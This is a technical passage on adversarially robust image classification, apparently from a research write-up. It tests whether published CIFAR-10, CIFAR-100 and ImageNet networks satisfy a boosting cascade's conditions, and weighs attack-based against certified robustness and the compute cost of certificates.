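Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same type of CIFAR-10 network at several radii and attacked each one at several radii. A cascade with γ = 4/255 needs robustness at 8/255, so the last column compares the networks by their natural error divided by their robust accuracy at that radius. This ratio is roughly ε′/β, the first term in the bound on a cascade's robust risk, so lower is better.

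| Training radius | Natural error | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 5.33% | 14.12% | 0.38 |
| 2/255 | 6.78% | 28.29% | 0.24 |
| 4/255 | 9.09% | 39.79% | 0.23 |
| 8/255 | 13.60% | 45.09% | 0.30 |

Following Blum and colleagues' recipe would mean training at 8/255, because that is 2γ. Training at that radius gives the highest robust accuracy at 8/255, but training at 4/255 gives a better ratio because it causes fewer natural errors. The theorem only requires the finished network to be stable at 2γ on some inputs, so an experimenter can choose the training radius that achieves this with the fewest errors.

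Hou and Liu's own proposal is a single network that takes the expected size of the attack as an additional input. It reaches 94.56% accuracy on unperturbed images and 46.63% at 8/255, but with different settings of that input. Each setting is in effect a different predictor, and the theorem needs both properties in the same predictor, so the ratio of about 0.12 calculated from these figures does not show that the condition is met.

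### The first round

Boosting can reach any target if the natural error is below β/2 in every round, where β is the probability of the robust region for the enlarged set. Papers usually report robust accuracy instead of β, which leaves out inputs where the network is stable but wrong. Let e be the natural error and r the robust accuracy at radius 2γ. Then β is between r and r + e, which gives a simple test of the condition.

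- If e is below r/2, the network passes.
- If e is at least r, it fails, because β/2 is then at most (r + e)/2, which is no more than e.
- If e is in between, the result depends on how many of the network's mistakes are stable.

Robustness figures measured with attacks can only show a provisional pass, since a better attack might lower r. Certificates, which are proofs of robustness, give firmer results. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents networks with certificates for changes of limited Euclidean length. The table applies the test to its largest networks and to some of the networks above. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

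| Data | Network | Type of change | γ | Natural error | Robust accuracy at 2γ | First round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Huang and colleagues | each pixel | 4/255 | 4.87% | 72.03% | passes |
| CIFAR-100 | Huang and colleagues | each pixel | 4/255 | 30.05% | 37.43% | in between |
| ImageNet | Huang and colleagues | each pixel | 2/255 | 23.70% | 56.42% | passes |
| CIFAR-10 | *SORA* | each pixel | 8/255 | 32.34% | 27.12% | fails |
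| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | Euclidean | 36/255 | 7.3% | 68.6% (certified) | passes |
| CIFAR-100 | Hu and colleagues | Euclidean | 36/255 | 36.4% | 39.2% (certified) | in between |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | Euclidean | 18/255 | 43.0% | 41.2% (certified) | fails |

CIFAR-10 networks comfortably meet the condition when γ is half the usual radius. But Theorem 1 can guarantee a robust risk of 10% only if the natural error is at most 3.6%, and the first network's is higher. That network would need the second layer of boosting, which takes thousands of training runs.

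At the usual radius of 8/255, the network trained at 16/255 fails. The best networks trained at 8/255 may do better because they make so few natural errors. The leader on RobustBench misclassifies 6.4% of images, so it would pass if its robust region at 16/255 had a probability above 12.8%. The 2020 network's region had a probability of 18%, even though that network was far less robust at 8/255 than the leader. The leader therefore probably passes the first round, although RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks for pixelwise changes only at 8/255.

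### The inputs that remain

After the first round, β-RoBoost removes the covered inputs, and the learner has to pass the test again on those that remain. The CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues shows how much harder the second test could be. For γ = 36/255, the published figures divide the test images as follows, assuming the network has no certificate at 72/255 for any image it gets wrong.

| Result for the first network | Share of all images | Share of the remainder |
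| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, with a certificate at 72/255 | 68.6% | removed |
| Right, with a certificate at 36/255 but not 72/255 | 13.1% | 42% |
| Right, with no certificate at 36/255 | 11.0% | 35% |
| Wrong | 7.3% | 23% |

The first network's error rate is 7.3% overall but 23% on the remainder. If a second network, trained on the remainder, also had an error rate of 23% there, it would have to be stable at 72/255 on more than 46% of these images to meet the condition, and the first network could certify none of them at that radius. If the second network were stable on only 10% of them, its error rate there would have to be below 5%.

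A network trained only on hard images might do better on them than the first network did, or it might do worse because it has fewer examples. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures above, because they were all measured on whole test sets. The nearest earlier evidence is discouraging, since natural error rose when Wong and colleagues added residual networks trained on the harder CIFAR-10 images. But their first network already misclassified nearly a third of images, so it was a poor starting point.

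There would be something to gain if later rounds went as well as the first. With a natural error of 7.3% and coverage of 68.6% in each of three rounds, the bound on the cascade's robust risk would be

7.3% × (1 + 0.314 + 0.314²) + 0.314³ ≈ 10.3% + 3.1% = 13.4%.

The first network alone has no correct certificate at 36/255 for 18.3% of images, so the cascade would be a clear improvement.

A cascade can also be worse than its first network. Turning the first network into an abstaining classifier gives up the guarantee for the 13.1% of images that it protects at 36/255 but not at 72/255. An adversary may be able to make it abstain on these images, and a later network could then label them wrongly. Theorem 1 allows any default label, so the cascade can recover most of this loss by using the first network's label whenever every abstaining classifier abstains. By Lemma 3, the cascade then labels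 these images correctly as long as the later networks label the unperturbed versions correctly. In a cascade of two networks, the second would be worth adding if it protected more of the 11.0% group than it mislabelled of the 13.1% group.

Later rounds also need enough data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and if the first network covered 68.6% of them, about 15,700 would remain. There would probably be fewer, since networks tend to do better on images they trained on. The remaining images would also not be a random sample of hard images.

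Synthetic images could help. Huang and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network with 50 million images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. An experimenter could generate new images in each round and keep only those that earlier networks do not cover, but the theorem's guarantee would then apply to the generator's distribution instead of real photographs. The synthetic images may also include too few hard cases, because Huang and colleagues cite a finding that images of this kind are easier to classify than real ones.

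### Are the classes far enough apart?

Overlap between the classes in CIFAR-10 does not seem to explain the low accuracy at 16/255. By the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, a single predictor could be right and stable within 16/255 of every training image, but current training methods do not find one. Such a predictor is possible up to a radius of about 27/255, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, so the distances would allow even γ = 13/255.

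A small allowed change can still make a picture unrecognisable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated a leading network. A few people and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. From their answers, the researchers judged 727 of the attacked images to be invalid, which is about 7% of the 10,000 images in the test set. They concluded that robust accuracy has a limit below 100%.

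This is consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because robust risk still counts the original image's label as correct. A predictor could classify all the invalid images correctly, but only by detecting traces of the original that people cannot see. Invalid images should be more common at 16/255, which is another reason to prefer a learner that is stable at 2γ on only some inputs.

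### Certificates for filtering and prediction

A cascade needs certificates at radius 2γ to filter its training examples and at radius γ to decide whether each abstaining classifier answers. If a network has a certificate at radius 2γ around x, training filters out x, so the network's abstaining classifier must later answer on every perturbation of x.

Certificates based on a Lipschitz bound guarantee this. A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its scores can change as the input moves. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius for Euclidean changes as

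C(x) = M(x)/(√2 L),

where M(x) is the gap between the two highest scores. If the input moves by a distance d, the gap shrinks by at most √2 L d, so the certified radius shrinks by at most d. An image with a certified radius of 80/255 still has at least 44/255 after an attack of size 36/255. For γ = 36/255, the abstaining classifier therefore still answers, and Lemma 3 holds with these certificates in place of an exact check.

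A failed attack gives no such assurance. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a network whose accuracy at 8/255 is 51.31% under a common attack, PGD with 50 steps, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. Filtering examples with PGD would have wrongly removed about 9% of all images, even though AutoAttack defeats the network on them. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports a smaller gap for the RobustBench leader, whose accuracy is 78.21% under the 50-step attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Nobody knows how much further a better attack would lower either network's accuracy.

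The computation needed for a certificate depends heavily on the method. Suppose a cascade has 30 rounds, starts with 50,000 training images and removes a tenth of the remaining images in each round. Filtering then requires about 476,000 certificates. With a Lipschitz bound, each certificate takes one run of the network. Randomized smoothing often takes far more, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results with 100,000 noisy samples. At 100,000 runs per certificate, filtering would take almost 48 billion runs.

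Classifying one image takes up to 30 certificates if the early classifiers abstain, and an adversary may be able to make them abstain. Thirty certificates require 30 classifier runs with a Lipschitz bound, or three million with smoothing at 100,000 samples per certificate. Exact verification is impractical for large networks. Brau and colleagues note that it is NP-complete for common types of network, so no efficient general method is known.

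The networks that are easiest to certify are not those that perform best under attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by up to 8/255 can change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 443/255. Filtering for a cascade against such changes with a Euclidean certificate would require a radius of 887/255. Hu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results only up to a radius of 108/255, at which their largest network is both correct and certified on 55.8% of images.

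The best CIFAR-10 network of Huang and colleagues is a transformer. Transformers rely on a mechanism called attention, which in its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the formula for C(x) does not apply. Researchers have built modified versions with a Lipschitz bound, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.
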